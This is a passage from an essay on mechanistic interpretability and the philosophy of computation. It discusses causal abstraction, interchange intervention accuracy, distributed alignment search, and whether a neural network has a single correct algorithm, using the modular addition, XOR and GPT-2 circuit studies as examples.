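Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, looked for such differences in trained networks. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers modulo 59, which means subtracting 59 if the sum is 59 or more. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, so all of them can be tested. Two of the networks gave perfect answers, but Zhong and colleagues argued that these networks used different procedures, which the researchers named Clock and Pizza.

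Both procedures start by placing the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The Clock then adds angles. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These add up to 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, the position of 1. Since the network stores coordinates instead of angles, it has to multiply coordinates to add the angles, using identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

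The Pizza takes the midpoint of the two positions. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies inside the circle in the direction of 15°, and doubling that angle gives 30° again. Other pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, some on the opposite side, at 195°, but doubling 195° gives 390°, which is the same direction as 30°. The doubling needs only absolute values, not multiplication of inputs, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*.

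The network gives every possible answer *c* a score and outputs the answer with the highest score. If *w* is the angle between consecutive numbers on the circle, the scores are:

- Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Both scores are highest when *c* is the correct sum. The extra factor in the Pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On the 12-hour clock, 7 + 6 and 10 + 3 both give 1, but the factor is 0.97 for 7 + 6 and 0.26 for 10 + 3. For numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, the midpoint is the centre and has no direction. The trained network made up for this weakness by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each.

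These formulas predict measurable differences, and Zhong and colleagues found them.

| Measurement | Pizza network | Clock network |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

*Distance irrelevance* is the variation in the correct answer's score among inputs with the same *a* − *b*, divided by its variation among all inputs. It is low if the score depends mainly on *a* − *b*, as the Pizza formula implies. *Gradient symmetricity* measures whether a small change in the coordinates of *a* affects a score in the same way as the same change in the coordinates of *b*. The effects are the same if the network averages the coordinates, but generally not if it multiplies them as the Clock does. For the last row, the researchers kept only the main circles in the stored positions. When they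 kept just one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at particular values of *a* − *b*, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on *a* − *b*.

A behaviourist can count the first of these measurements as behavioural evidence, since scores are outputs that a tester may be able to see. The other two require access to the network's internals.

One step in the Pizza account also rests on input-output testing. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues listed a layer's outputs for every possible input to establish that it doubles the angle, but did not work out how it does so. Any account of a network's steps has to stop at some level of detail, and each step at that level is a rule checked by its behaviour. The mechanistic view differs from the behavioural one in that the network's parts must pass the test as well as the whole.

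Later work disputes the split between Clock and Pizza. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. They grouped the neurons that used the same circle, rather than studying neurons one at a time. In both networks, the values entering such a group formed a flat disc, the shape that results from adding pairs of points on a circle. This is the Pizza's method, which nobody had previously reported in a Clock network. They concluded that both networks run the same algorithm and that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a single algorithm, but at a more abstract level. It describes both networks, "despite their low level differences", as carrying out an approximate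 version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders.

The measurements in the table still need explaining, so part of the disagreement is about how different two computations must be to count as two algorithms. The disagreement shows that researchers can have every weight of a tiny network and still disagree about its steps. It does not refute the mechanistic view, since both sides argue from internal evidence and assume that the question has an answer. But they need a test whose criteria for a match are set in advance.

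### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction provides such a test. An algorithm passes if changing one of its intermediate values always has the same effect as changing the matching state inside the network. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first computes *x* + *y* and then adds *z*. The test has four steps:

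1. Write the algorithm as a set of variables, each with a function that computes it from earlier variables. Here the intermediate variable is *S* = *x* + *y*, and the output is *S* + *z*.
2. Choose an alignment. This assigns a part of the network to each variable, along with an *alignment map*, a function that translates the state of that part into a value of the variable.
3. Perform an *interchange intervention*. Run the network on one input, the source, and record the state of the part assigned to *S*. Then run it on another input, the base, but replace that part's state with the recorded one and let the rest of the computation continue.
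4. Make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the outputs. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), the value of *S* from the source is 9, so the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12. The network should also output 12, although the correct sum for the base is 6.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, state the general condition as an equation. Let L be the network, H the algorithm and τ the alignment map. Write L_i(x) for the result of running the network on input x with the change i to its internal state. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under τ if

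τ(L_i(x)) = H_τ(i)(τ(x))

for every input x and every change i that has a counterpart in the algorithm. In other words, changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then changing the algorithm.

Trained networks rarely meet this condition exactly, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that IIA is ordinary accuracy when the base and the source are always the same input, because the swap then changes nothing. The test therefore includes the behavioural test as a special case and adds many more comparisons. In the paper's example, four objects can each have one of three shapes, which gives 3⁴ = 81 inputs but 81² = 6,561 pairs of a base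 and a source.

The test also improves on an older method, the diagnostic classifier, which is a small model that researchers train to read some quantity from a network's internal states. A diagnostic classifier can succeed even if the network never uses that quantity, whereas an interchange intervention changes the output as predicted only if the swapped state influences the output.

### Swapping values in XOR

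The XOR algorithms are small enough to test by hand. The base input (0, 0) and the source input (1, 1) both give the output 0, so ordinary testing shows no difference between them.

| | OR/NAND version | AND-NOT version |
|---|---|---|
| Middle values on the base (0, 0) | a OR b = 0, a NAND b = 1 | a AND NOT b = 0, NOT a AND b = 0 |
| Middle values on the source (1, 1) | a OR b = 1, a NAND b = 0 | a AND NOT b = 0, NOT a AND b = 0 |
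| Output after swapping the first value | 1 AND 1 = **1** | 0 OR 0 = **0** |
| Output after swapping the second value | 0 AND 0 = **0** | 0 OR 0 = **0** |
| Output after swapping both | 1 AND 0 = **0** | 0 OR 0 = **0** |

Replacing the base's value of "a OR b" with the source's makes the OR/NAND version output 1. In the AND-NOT version, the base and source have the same intermediate values, so swapping any of them cannot change the output. If a network outputs 1 after a swap with this base and source, the AND-NOT version cannot correctly describe the states involved.

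The example also shows how far IIA can fall below ordinary accuracy. Suppose a network runs the AND-NOT version with one unit for each middle value, and someone claims that it runs the OR/NAND version, with "a OR b" in one unit and "a NAND b" in the other. With four bases, four sources and two variables, there are 32 ways to swap a single value. The network's output matches the claim's prediction in 20 of them, so IIA is 62.5% even though the claim predicts every ordinary output correctly. Assigning "a OR b" and "a NAND b" to the opposite units gives the same score.

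If both variables have to be in the middle layer, no alignment map can make the claim true. That layer has the same state for (0, 0) and (1, 1), but "a OR b" is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, so the state does not contain the value of "a OR b". The mechanistic view therefore gives a definite answer for the pair that exhaustive testing could not separate, provided that there are some limits on where and how the variables may be encoded.

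### Distributed alignment search

In real networks, a variable seldom has its own unit. Geiger and colleagues use a network that computes "a and b" to show how this affects the test. The network treats its two inputs as a point on a plane and rotates that point by 20° to get its two hidden values. It outputs True if the hidden values add up to more than 1.8.

The base here is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). If the first hidden value stood for *a*, swapping it in from the source should give "1 and 1", which is True. The first hidden value is 0.60 on the source, and the second is 0.94 on the base. They sum to 1.54, so the network outputs False and the algorithm appears to fail. But if we first rotate the hidden point back by 20°, its coordinates are exactly *a* and *b*. Swapping the first coordinate now gives (1, 1), which becomes (0.60, 1.28) when we restore the rotation. These sum to 1.88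 and the network outputs True, so the first swap failed because of the choice of axes.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds suitable axes automatically. The researcher chooses a layer, an algorithm and the number of dimensions to assign to each variable. DAS starts with an arbitrary rotation of the layer's activations, which are the values of its neurons. For each base and source, it rotates both sets of activations, replaces the base's chosen coordinates with the source's, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. It then compares the output with the algorithm's prediction and adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the error. This is gradient descent, which is also used to train networks, but here only the rotation changes. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version that also learns how many dimensions each variable needs.

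A rotation is reversible and preserves distances, so it changes how the activations are described without adding or removing information. Alignment maps can be far more flexible than rotations, but that flexibility weakens the test.

### Hierarchical equality

The main demonstration of DAS uses a task from psychology. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is True if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True, but (A, B, C, C) is False.

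Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network that solved the task perfectly, including for objects it had not met in training. They then compared three algorithms, all of which also solve it perfectly:

- *Both equalities* works out whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then compares the two results.
- *Left equality only* has a single intermediate variable, for whether the left pair matches, and leaves the rest to the final step.
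- *First object* merely stores the identity of the first object and leaves all the comparisons to the final step.

The table gives IIA in the network's first layer. The DAS column gives the best of three searches for each of six combinations of layer width and number of swapped dimensions. The other columns give IIA when each variable must occupy whole neurons, using either a brute-force search over groups of neurons or the whole-neuron alignment closest to the one DAS learned.

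| Algorithm | DAS | Brute-force search | Closest whole-neuron alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 0.88–1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Left equality only | 0.85–0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| First object | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The first-object algorithm scored no better than guessing, which would score about 0.5 with two possible outputs. This is good reason to reject it for this layer, even though it predicts every answer the network gives. The score of 1.00 for both equalities means that every swap in that setting had the predicted effect. DAS learned the rotation from the same data, so the score shows that a suitable rotation exists for those cases, but not whether it works on new ones.

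A network that computes both equalities also computes the left one, so "left equality only" describes the same process in less detail. Its high scores are therefore not evidence for a competing account. In principle it should score as high as "both equalities", and it probably scores lower because the search was imperfect.

The researchers then asked whether the network represented "the left pair matches" or only stored the objects for a later layer to compare. They looked for the first object's identity within the part of the activations that DAS had assigned to left equality. IIA was again about 0.5, which suggests that the network had computed the relation and was no longer relying on the objects at that point.

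A second experiment shows why this check matters. Geiger and colleagues studied BERT, a 2018 language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence implies another when a single word differs. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". An algorithm with one variable for negation and another for whether the first word implies the second reached an IIA of 1.00. But the states assigned to the second variable split almost perfectly into one part for each word, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. The network was storing the two words, from which a later step could derive the relation. Replacing the stored pair with a pair from another input also replaces the relation, so the original test could not distinguish storing the words from computing the relation. The perfect IIA would have wrongly supported a claim that BERT had already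 computed the relation at this layer.

### Why causal structure might count as computation

A critic may accept these results and still ask why matching causes and effects should count as running an algorithm. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) answer that a computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation, so it should tell us what would happen if things were different and what we could change to get a different result. Their proposed principle, "No Computation without Abstraction", is that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system, possibly after a one-to-one redescription of the system's states, such as a rotation.

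The principle gives a necessary condition, and they use an awkward circuit for hierarchical equality to test whether it is also sufficient. The circuit computes the final answer from all four objects in one step and copies it to the output. It also computes whether the left pair matches, but nothing uses that value. It never compares the right pair as a separate step. Yet the right pair matches exactly when the unused value and the final answer agree, so we can redescribe the circuit's state as "left pair matches, right pair matches" without losing information. Under that description, the standard algorithm is a causal abstraction of the circuit, although changing "left pair matches" while leaving "right pair matches" alone requires replacing two of the circuit's functions at once. Many people would nonetheless deny that the circuit runs the standard algorithm.

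The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a more general form of this worry, arguing that if any mapping between physical states and computational states is acceptable, nearly everything implements nearly every computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that a similar result holds for neural networks if the redescription can be arbitrarily complicated. They do not think this makes the idea empty, because even a contrived redescription gives instructions for controlling the network in the algorithm's terms. If the aim is only to explain one fixed mapping from inputs to outputs, they find it hard to see what more anyone could ask, so they are inclined to treat the condition as sufficient too.

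They add that we usually want more from an explanation, because we have seen only a small part of what a system does. Suppose a child succeeds at hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If the child works out whether each pair matches and then compares the results, we should expect success with arrows too, provided the child can tell up from down. This prediction depends on the algorithm using states that are natural to the system, so that new inputs can enter the same process. A contrived redescription that fits only the cases already tested gives no reason to expect success on new ones. In their view, this may justify preferring simple maps such as rotations. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used variables found with linear maps to help predict how language models would behave on unfamiliar versions of a task.

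This is the most useful part of the defence, but it concedes a lot to the behaviourist. If the steps matter because they predict outputs on new inputs, they are evidence about behaviour, and excellent evidence when the domain is too large to test, but a correct explanation would not have to describe them. The argument also does not apply to the XOR pair, which has no new inputs. There the mechanist has to appeal to the effects of editing, retraining and damage, or insist that a statement about steps is true only if the steps occur. A behaviourist could answer by widening the domain again to include the outputs of edited and damaged networks. But predicting those outputs requires information about the inside of the network, so the two views would then differ very little in practice.

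### What a high IIA licenses

A high IIA is meant to show that a part of a network carries the information in the matching variable, and that the network uses this information in the way the algorithm specifies. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues used the method to study why a BERT-based model scored 88% on a hard set of problems about whether one sentence implies another, while a simpler network scored 46%. Only the BERT-based model showed part of the structure of the algorithm that had generated the correct answers. This structure is a plausible reason for its success, but the comparison cannot prove it because the networks also differed in design and prior training.

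A low score is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the algorithm is wrong, or that the researchers searched the wrong layer or used the wrong kind of map. The two-equalities algorithm scored 1.00 with a rotation, but if the researchers had considered only alignments with whole neurons, it would have scored between 0.60 and 0.73 and they might well have rejected it.

A powerful search can also find a rule in a network that doesn't implement it. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks, which did no better than chance at hierarchical equality. IIA stayed near chance in small networks but rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16 numbers of the input, because the search had so much random structure to exploit. An IIA of 0.8 therefore means little until we know what the same search achieves on an untrained network of the same size.

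An algorithm can score perfectly without being the only one that fits. Méloux and colleagues found rival algorithms that all passed on the same small network. To confirm a model's account of its own steps, a researcher also has to show that the plausible alternatives fail, as the first-object algorithm did.

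## The view that there may be no single right algorithm

Méloux and colleagues found that, for a very small network, many different explanations of the network's behaviour usually pass the tests used in mechanistic interpretability. They call an explanation *identifiable* if it is the only one that passes a fixed set of tests. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if data can determine a unique value for each of its parameters.

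### Two ways to search for an explanation

A complete explanation has to cover what algorithm the network runs and where in the network each step happens. Researchers can start with either.

In the *where-then-what* strategy, the researcher first looks for a *circuit*, a subset of the network's neurons and connections that still gives the right outputs when it runs without the rest. The researcher then interprets the circuit by working out what each neuron computes. An interpretation passes if it is *consistent*, meaning that translating the activations into the algorithm's values and then taking the algorithm's next step gives the same result as letting the network take the step and then translating.

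In the *what-then-where* strategy, the researcher first picks a candidate algorithm, then searches the network for neurons whose states match the algorithm's intermediate values. The researcher scores each match by its IIA, the share of interchange interventions that turn out as the algorithm predicts.

In a large network, neither search can cover every possibility, because *n* connections have 2^*n* subsets. But a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output has only 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 connections, so a computer can check all 262,144 subsets.

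### The XOR network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network of this size to compute XOR perfectly, then ran each of its possible circuits in isolation. They found 85 circuits that reproduced XOR without error.

They interpreted each circuit layer by layer. For every neuron, they looked for a threshold that splits its activations into a low group, read as 0, and a high group, read as 1, so that the result matches some logic gate applied to the neurons feeding it. If several gates matched, they kept them all. Each circuit had 535.8 interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

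The algorithm-first search covered only two algorithms for XOR on the same network. Both fitted perfectly, with an IIA of 1, in a combined 159 different ways, not counting matches that a broader match already covered.

The researchers left out trivial variants that only swap 0 and 1, to avoid inflating the number of interpretations. The number is too low, however, because they considered only gates that occupy a single neuron.

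A second XOR network of the same size shows where the interpretations come from. One of its circuits has 24 interpretations. In half of them, one neuron in the first hidden layer computes "a NAND b" and another computes "a NOR b", which is 1 only if both inputs are 0. Both feed N, a neuron in the second hidden layer whose activation has three levels.

| Input | a NAND b | a NOR b | Activation of N | N, threshold 0.777 | N, threshold 0.987 |
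|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | middle | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | high | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | low | 0 | 0 |

N computes "not both inputs are 1" with the lower threshold, but already computes XOR with the higher one. Both readings pass the consistency test, but they give different accounts of the final step. In some of the 24 interpretations the output neuron copies N, and in others it negates only the neuron next to N.

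Some interpretations differ only in cases that never arise. With the lower threshold, N could be computing "NAND or NOR", or it could just be repeating the value of NAND. The two differ only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, and no input produces that combination. An interchange intervention can produce it by running the network on (1, 1) and replacing the NOR neuron's state with its state on (0, 0). If N then rises above 0.777, it is not just repeating NAND. The consistency test is therefore weaker than it could be, and interventions like this one might rule out many of the 45,543 interpretations.

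The algorithm-first search already uses such interventions, and it was more selective. Only 4 of the 56 formulas for XOR fitted the second network. These included the OR/NAND version but not the AND-NOT version, so the method can separate the pair that input-output testing cannot. But the search did not find a unique location, because either of two neurons in the first hidden layer could serve as "a OR b".

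### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the enumeration on networks trained on various logic gates, with hidden layers two to five neurons wide. As the width increased, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit figures are lower bounds because they examined only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

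When networks were trained on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then did not change significantly. This is probably because a network that computes more gates has less room for redundant computation. Training to a very low error only modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, and even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

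To go beyond logic gates, the researchers trained a network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST images. The network has 784 inputs, two layers of 128 neurons, three layers of three neurons, and a single output. They split it at the first three-neuron layer and found 3,209 valid circuits in the small final part. Any valid circuit in the first part can continue through any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits if it has any. This is limited evidence about large networks, because the part they enumerated was about as small as the XOR network.

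### When two explanations conflict

Two explanations of the same behaviour can be compatible, like "both equalities" and "left equality only" in the hierarchical equality task. Explanatory pluralists hold that this is common in science, because explanations serve different purposes and simplify in different ways. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude such cases. They count two explanations as incompatible if both explain the same behaviour using the same strategy, but give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

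Explanations that are incompatible in this sense need not contradict each other. "This neuron carries *a* OR *b*" and "that neuron carries *a* OR *b*" can both be true. They conflict only if each is meant as the whole account, as researchers imply when they speak of "the" circuit for a task. The readings of N are similar, since a fuller description would mention all three levels and make both thresholds unnecessary. A mechanist can therefore accept much of the enumeration and conclude that a network may do several things at once and that a short description captures only some of them. The indeterminacy view needs a further argument to show that there is no fact about which algorithm a network runs.

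### The gate that computes AND or OR

Philosophers of computation have an argument for this view. In *The indeterminacy of computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) describe an electrical gate with two inputs and one output. Every voltage is either low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high (1.0 to 1.5 volts), and the output is high only if both inputs are high.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means True | If low means True |
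|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | False, False → False | True, True → True |
| low | high | low | False, True → False | True, False → True |
| high | low | low | True, False → False | False, True → True |
| high | high | high | True, True → True | False, False → False |

The gate computes AND if high means True, and OR if low means True. A complete physical description of it doesn't favour either labelling. In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Copeland and Shagrir (2026) say a computation is indeterminate when the system might be computing any of several functions and there is no fact of the matter about which. Indeterminacy is a stronger claim than underdetermination, where there may be a fact that the evidence doesn't reveal.

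A few functions avoid this problem because swapping True and False everywhere in their tables leaves them unchanged. NOT is one example. Four of the 16 functions of two True-or-False inputs have this property, and Fresco and colleagues show that the share shrinks quickly as inputs are added. With five inputs, it is one in 65,536. They use this result to answer the objection that only small systems are affected. But the result counts all possible functions equally, and the functions that brains or trained networks compute may not be typical.

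The XOR enumeration contains an example of this kind. Two of the four formulas that fitted the second network, the OR/NAND version and "NOT ((a AND b) OR (a NOR b))", use the same neurons. The second formula has AND in place of NAND and NOR in place of OR, so the two differ only in which state of each neuron counts as 1. Most people would call this a difference in notation. It would be odd to mark a model's explanation wrong for giving "*a* AND *b*" as the first step because a researcher had labelled the same neuron "*a* NAND *b*".

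Indeterminacy can come from how we group a system's states, as well as from how we label them. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir draw this distinction in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*. Suppose a device has three voltage ranges, and its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and in the middle range otherwise. The device computes OR if we group the middle range with the high one as 1, and AND if we group it with the low one as 0. Neuron N, which has three levels and two thresholds, is an example of this in a trained network.

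The same problem affects continuous quantities. A slide rule adds lengths, but its markings are logarithmic, so the person using it multiplies numbers. We could not tell from the lengths alone whether it computes addition or multiplication.

Papayannopoulos and colleagues survey several proposals for deciding which rule a system implements. Some philosophers appeal to how the system interacts with its surroundings, others to what its states represent, and pragmatists to what the scientist wants to explain. *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* discusses an example in which the surroundings seem to matter. We would call a system an OR gate if it moves an arm whenever at least one of two sensors is stimulated, and an AND gate if it moves the arm only when both are. According to Fresco and colleagues, a system's own input-output behaviour determines the rule only in special cases, such as NOT. Anyone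 who says that a neuron computes AND rather than OR needs an extra explanatory step that draws on facts beyond that behaviour.

People decide which output of a neural network means "True", so the indeterminacy doesn't affect the claim that the whole network computes XOR, but it does affect claims about the intermediate values. The rest of the network gives those values a context, but the later weights act on them in the same way whatever anyone calls them. The argument from labels is therefore sound, but its consequences for self-explanations are modest. It shows that some disputes about steps are empty, such as whether a particular neuron computes AND or NAND. But the OR/NAND and AND-NOT versions of XOR differ in more than labels, because their intermediate values separate different inputs.

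### Accepting more than one explanation

A pragmatist can accept that there may be no single right algorithm. For the pragmatist, an explanation is good if it predicts what the network will do and helps people control it, and several explanations can be good at once. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes support for intervention as a key virtue of mechanistic explanations, since knowing which components are responsible for a behaviour helps people change it. If two accounts of a network both allow prediction and control, it is hard to say what an engineer would gain by learning which one is true.

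This view has a precedent in constructive empiricism, the philosophy of science that Bas van Fraassen set out in 1980. He held that science aims at theories that are *empirically adequate*, meaning that what they imply about observable things is true. Accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate, and doesn't require believing in the unobservable entities it mentions. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues mention them as theories that coexist despite positing different underlying entities.

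For constructive empiricism, the observable facts about a network are its activations and outputs, including those that follow an intervention. The variables of an algorithm belong to the theory. A constructive empiricist would accept "the network computes *a* OR *b* first" if everything it implies about activations and outputs is correct, and would accept a rival on the same terms. This standard can still rule out many accounts, as 52 of the 56 formulas for XOR failed on the second network. It is also stricter than the behavioural view, because an account of the steps has to get the results of interventions right as well as the ordinary outputs. A self-explanation could meet this standard, but so could other explanations.

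The weakness of the pragmatic view is that people judge predictive success by the tests they have run. Joshi and colleagues point to methods that worked locally and then failed, such as circuits that became unreliable when the inputs changed. Two explanations that are equally useful today may later lead to different decisions, and someone who had stopped looking for the difference would be unprepared. The pragmatist can reply that this justifies wider tests but doesn't require belief in a single true algorithm. I think that reply is philosophically sound, but in practice it requires researchers to keep comparing rival explanations, much as a realist would.

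### Stricter criteria

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the realist position. They hold that a trained network contains one idealised explanation of its own behaviour, and that a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches this one. In practice, the intermediate values an explanation gives for each layer must closely match the network's activations. On this view, if many explanations pass the tests, the tests were too lenient.

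Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter tests, since preferring the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation. IIA checks only the states that the algorithm's variables occupy. Full causal abstraction requires the algorithm to account for all of the network's states, and any omitted component needs a causal justification. In the second XOR network, one placement of the OR/NAND version assigns "*a* OR *b*" to one neuron and ignores another, but the other placement shows that changing the ignored neuron also changes the output. Neither placement would pass the stricter test as it stands, because an explanation would have to cover both neurons.

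A rule like this would certainly reduce the number of explanations, possibly to zero. An account that matches every activation exactly is a copy of the network, and nobody would call that an explanation. The researcher therefore has to decide how much mismatch to tolerate, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the right level of precision depends on the interpreter's purpose. Someone who needs a safety guarantee may want more detail than someone who wants to steer a model roughly. This supports much of the pluralist's position. The realist can still insist that there is one best explanation at each level of precision, but Méloux and colleagues did not run their enumeration under such a rule, so their results don't show whether that is true.

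### From toy networks to language models

Tiny networks may also be a poor guide to large ones. XOR has only four inputs, so an interpretation of a neuron has to fit four cases. A language model can receive an enormous range of inputs, each of which could rule out a wrong interpretation. It also learns many tasks at once, and doing so reduced the number of explanations in the small networks. But a language model has vastly more components, and the number of explanations grew with network size. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results might not carry over, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

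Later work suggests that underdetermination persists, at least for circuits. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They searched for a circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each got every answer right on its own. After 20 searches, the circuits had 11 connections in common.

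However, the criterion for success was loose, because a circuit only had to rate the right name above the wrong one. With another search method, Chen and colleagues compared this criterion with a stricter one, which required the circuit to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. Under the stricter criterion, the smallest overlap between any two circuits rose from 6% to 34%, so the circuits were more alike but still far from identical. The researchers still regard circuits as meaningful, but as one valid account among many.

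Different circuits may also carry out the same computation, so counting circuits can greatly overstate the number of algorithms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five open language models in the Pythia family, using a task that involves copying part of a sequence. They varied only how common the copied words and word fragments were. The circuits looked different, but connections found with rare words also worked for common ones, and internal states from one condition could replace those from another. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

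In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran circuit searches on GPT-2 small and the task with the two names. The searches used 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work, and produced a circuit in 7,561 cases. About 48% of these circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% mainly in late layers. The circuits' behaviour agreed hardly more often than chance, so they were not one mechanism described in different ways. But a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the disagreement was greatest among the smallest circuits, so some of it may reflect poor circuits rather than several good ones. In either case, two competent analysts could give contradictory accounts of the same model, and a self-explanation that mentioned early layers would look right to one and wrong to the other.

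Redundancy may also vary from one question to the next. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of groups of 12 neurons in three small language models. The models answered two-step questions, such as a riddle that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Replacing the group's activations with those from the first step often changed the answer to the first step's answer ("Simba" in this example). In 17 of the 28 cases where this worked, either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to change the answer. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the dividing line between less and more confident cases after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs confirmation.

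A network does sometimes have a single circuit for a task. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the attention heads, which move information between words, in five models that share GPT-2 small's design and differ only in their random starting point. In each model, exactly one pair of heads was enough to carry the answer to the task with the two names. GPT-2 small itself needed three heads. Whether there is a single circuit therefore depends on the network and on what counts as a circuit.

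Some claims about mechanism can be settled even when the circuit is not unique. For example, "some set of at most three heads carries the answer" is true whether one set qualifies or fifty do. As He and colleagues prove, a finite experiment can establish this kind of claim if the available interventions can distinguish the actual mechanism from every mechanism that would make the claim false. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, they established 220 of the 223 circuit claims they tested. A self-explanation that claims only that some part of the network does a certain job could likewise be correct even if other parts also do it.

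## How freely network states may be translated into the steps of an algorithm

Any test of a network's steps depends on the choice of alignment map, which translates the network's states into the steps of an algorithm. When Méloux and colleagues interpreted XOR circuits, they allowed only thresholds on single neurons, while Geiger and colleagues allowed rotations of a whole layer. The looser the limits on the map, the more algorithms fit a given network. A philosopher worked out in the 1980s what happens without any limits.

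### Putnam's rock

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam proved that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. An open system is a physical thing that its surroundings can affect, such as a rock. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each one. Shagrir's *Computation Implementation Cognition* compares this result with John Searle's claim that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. Both threaten the idea that a mind is a kind of computation, because if a rock runs every program, then running the right program cannot be what gives a person a mind.

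An automaton that alternates between two states might run through A, B, A, B. Heat and light keep altering a rock slightly, so its exact physical state is different in each of four minutes. If we call these states p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, we can define A as "p₁ or p₃" and B as "p₂ or p₄". Under this translation, the rock goes through A, B, A, B just as the automaton does. Different definitions would match the rock to any other four-step sequence.

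Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that the construction covers only what the rock happened to do. The automaton's table also covers cases that did not occur. If the machine were in state A, it would go to B next, however it had reached A. The same is not true of the rock. If someone had warmed it in the second minute, it would have entered a state outside the list, which the translation does not match to any state of the automaton. Chalmers also objected to physical states defined by arbitrary lists such as "p₁ or p₃". He argued that implementing a given automaton places a very strong constraint on a physical system under his own account of implementation, which is tied to a particular class of automata.

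In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defended against Chalmers the weaker claim that, over a finite period, every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton executing a program. A trace is the sequence of states in a single run. It specifies much less than an algorithm does, because it doesn't determine what would have happened on any other input.

Interchange interventions seem to supply the counterfactual test that Chalmers asked for, so it is surprising that Putnam's problem comes back.

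### A map for every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a theorem about alignment maps that can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. Given five assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task has an alignment map under which every interchange intervention gives the output that the algorithm predicts. IIA is then 100%. The assumptions are:

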